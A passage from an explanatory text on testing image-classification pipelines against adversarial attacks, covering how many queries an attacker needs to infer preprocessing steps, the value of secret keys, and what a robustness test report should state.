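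| What the attacker has to identify | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing, from a short list of common sizes | 49 |
| Cropping | 52 |
| JPEG quality | 70 |
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |

Each experiment covered ten models. The attack on a single picture used 5,000 queries, so even 632 more are a small addition, and the attacker makes them only once. They would cost about 25 cents at the price of the commercial image service mentioned earlier. A limit of 100 queries a day would delay the attacker by about a week.

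Secrecy lasts longer if the attacker can't list the possibilities. The method only recognises extractors that the attacker thought of, and a random extractor would make the labels harder to interpret. A secret key, like the one Google uses with Magika, creates far more possibilities than anyone could try, and Google can replace it after a leak. A resizing method is harder to replace, and anyone who has seen the code knows which one is used. The white-box test should therefore assume that the attacker knows everything about the pipeline except a key.

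### What the test report must state

Athalye and colleagues ask for claims specific enough that someone else can test them. For a complete pipeline, the report should state:

- the original features, file format and resolution, and the budget that applies to them
- every step of the extractor in order, with library versions and settings, and the distribution of any random choices
- what the attacker knows, how many queries the attacker can make and what the system returns
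- each attack, the range of settings tried, the number of iterations, any substitute gradients and the number of random draws per step
- accuracy on ordinary inputs with and without the protective step, and on inputs with random noise of the same size
- accuracy against the strongest attack on each input, measured on saved files with the deployed extractor
- the number of test inputs and, for a random system, the number of attempts the attacker gets

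A usable claim might be: "On 1,000 photographs of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the pipeline classified 76% correctly without an attack and 45% when a white-box attacker could change each pixel of the upload by 4/255." With 1,000 photographs, the 45% figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

The report should include the code, so others can try attacks the tester didn't think of. If an engineer later changes the extractor, even by updating the library that resizes pictures, the tester has to adapt the attacks to the new version and run them again.
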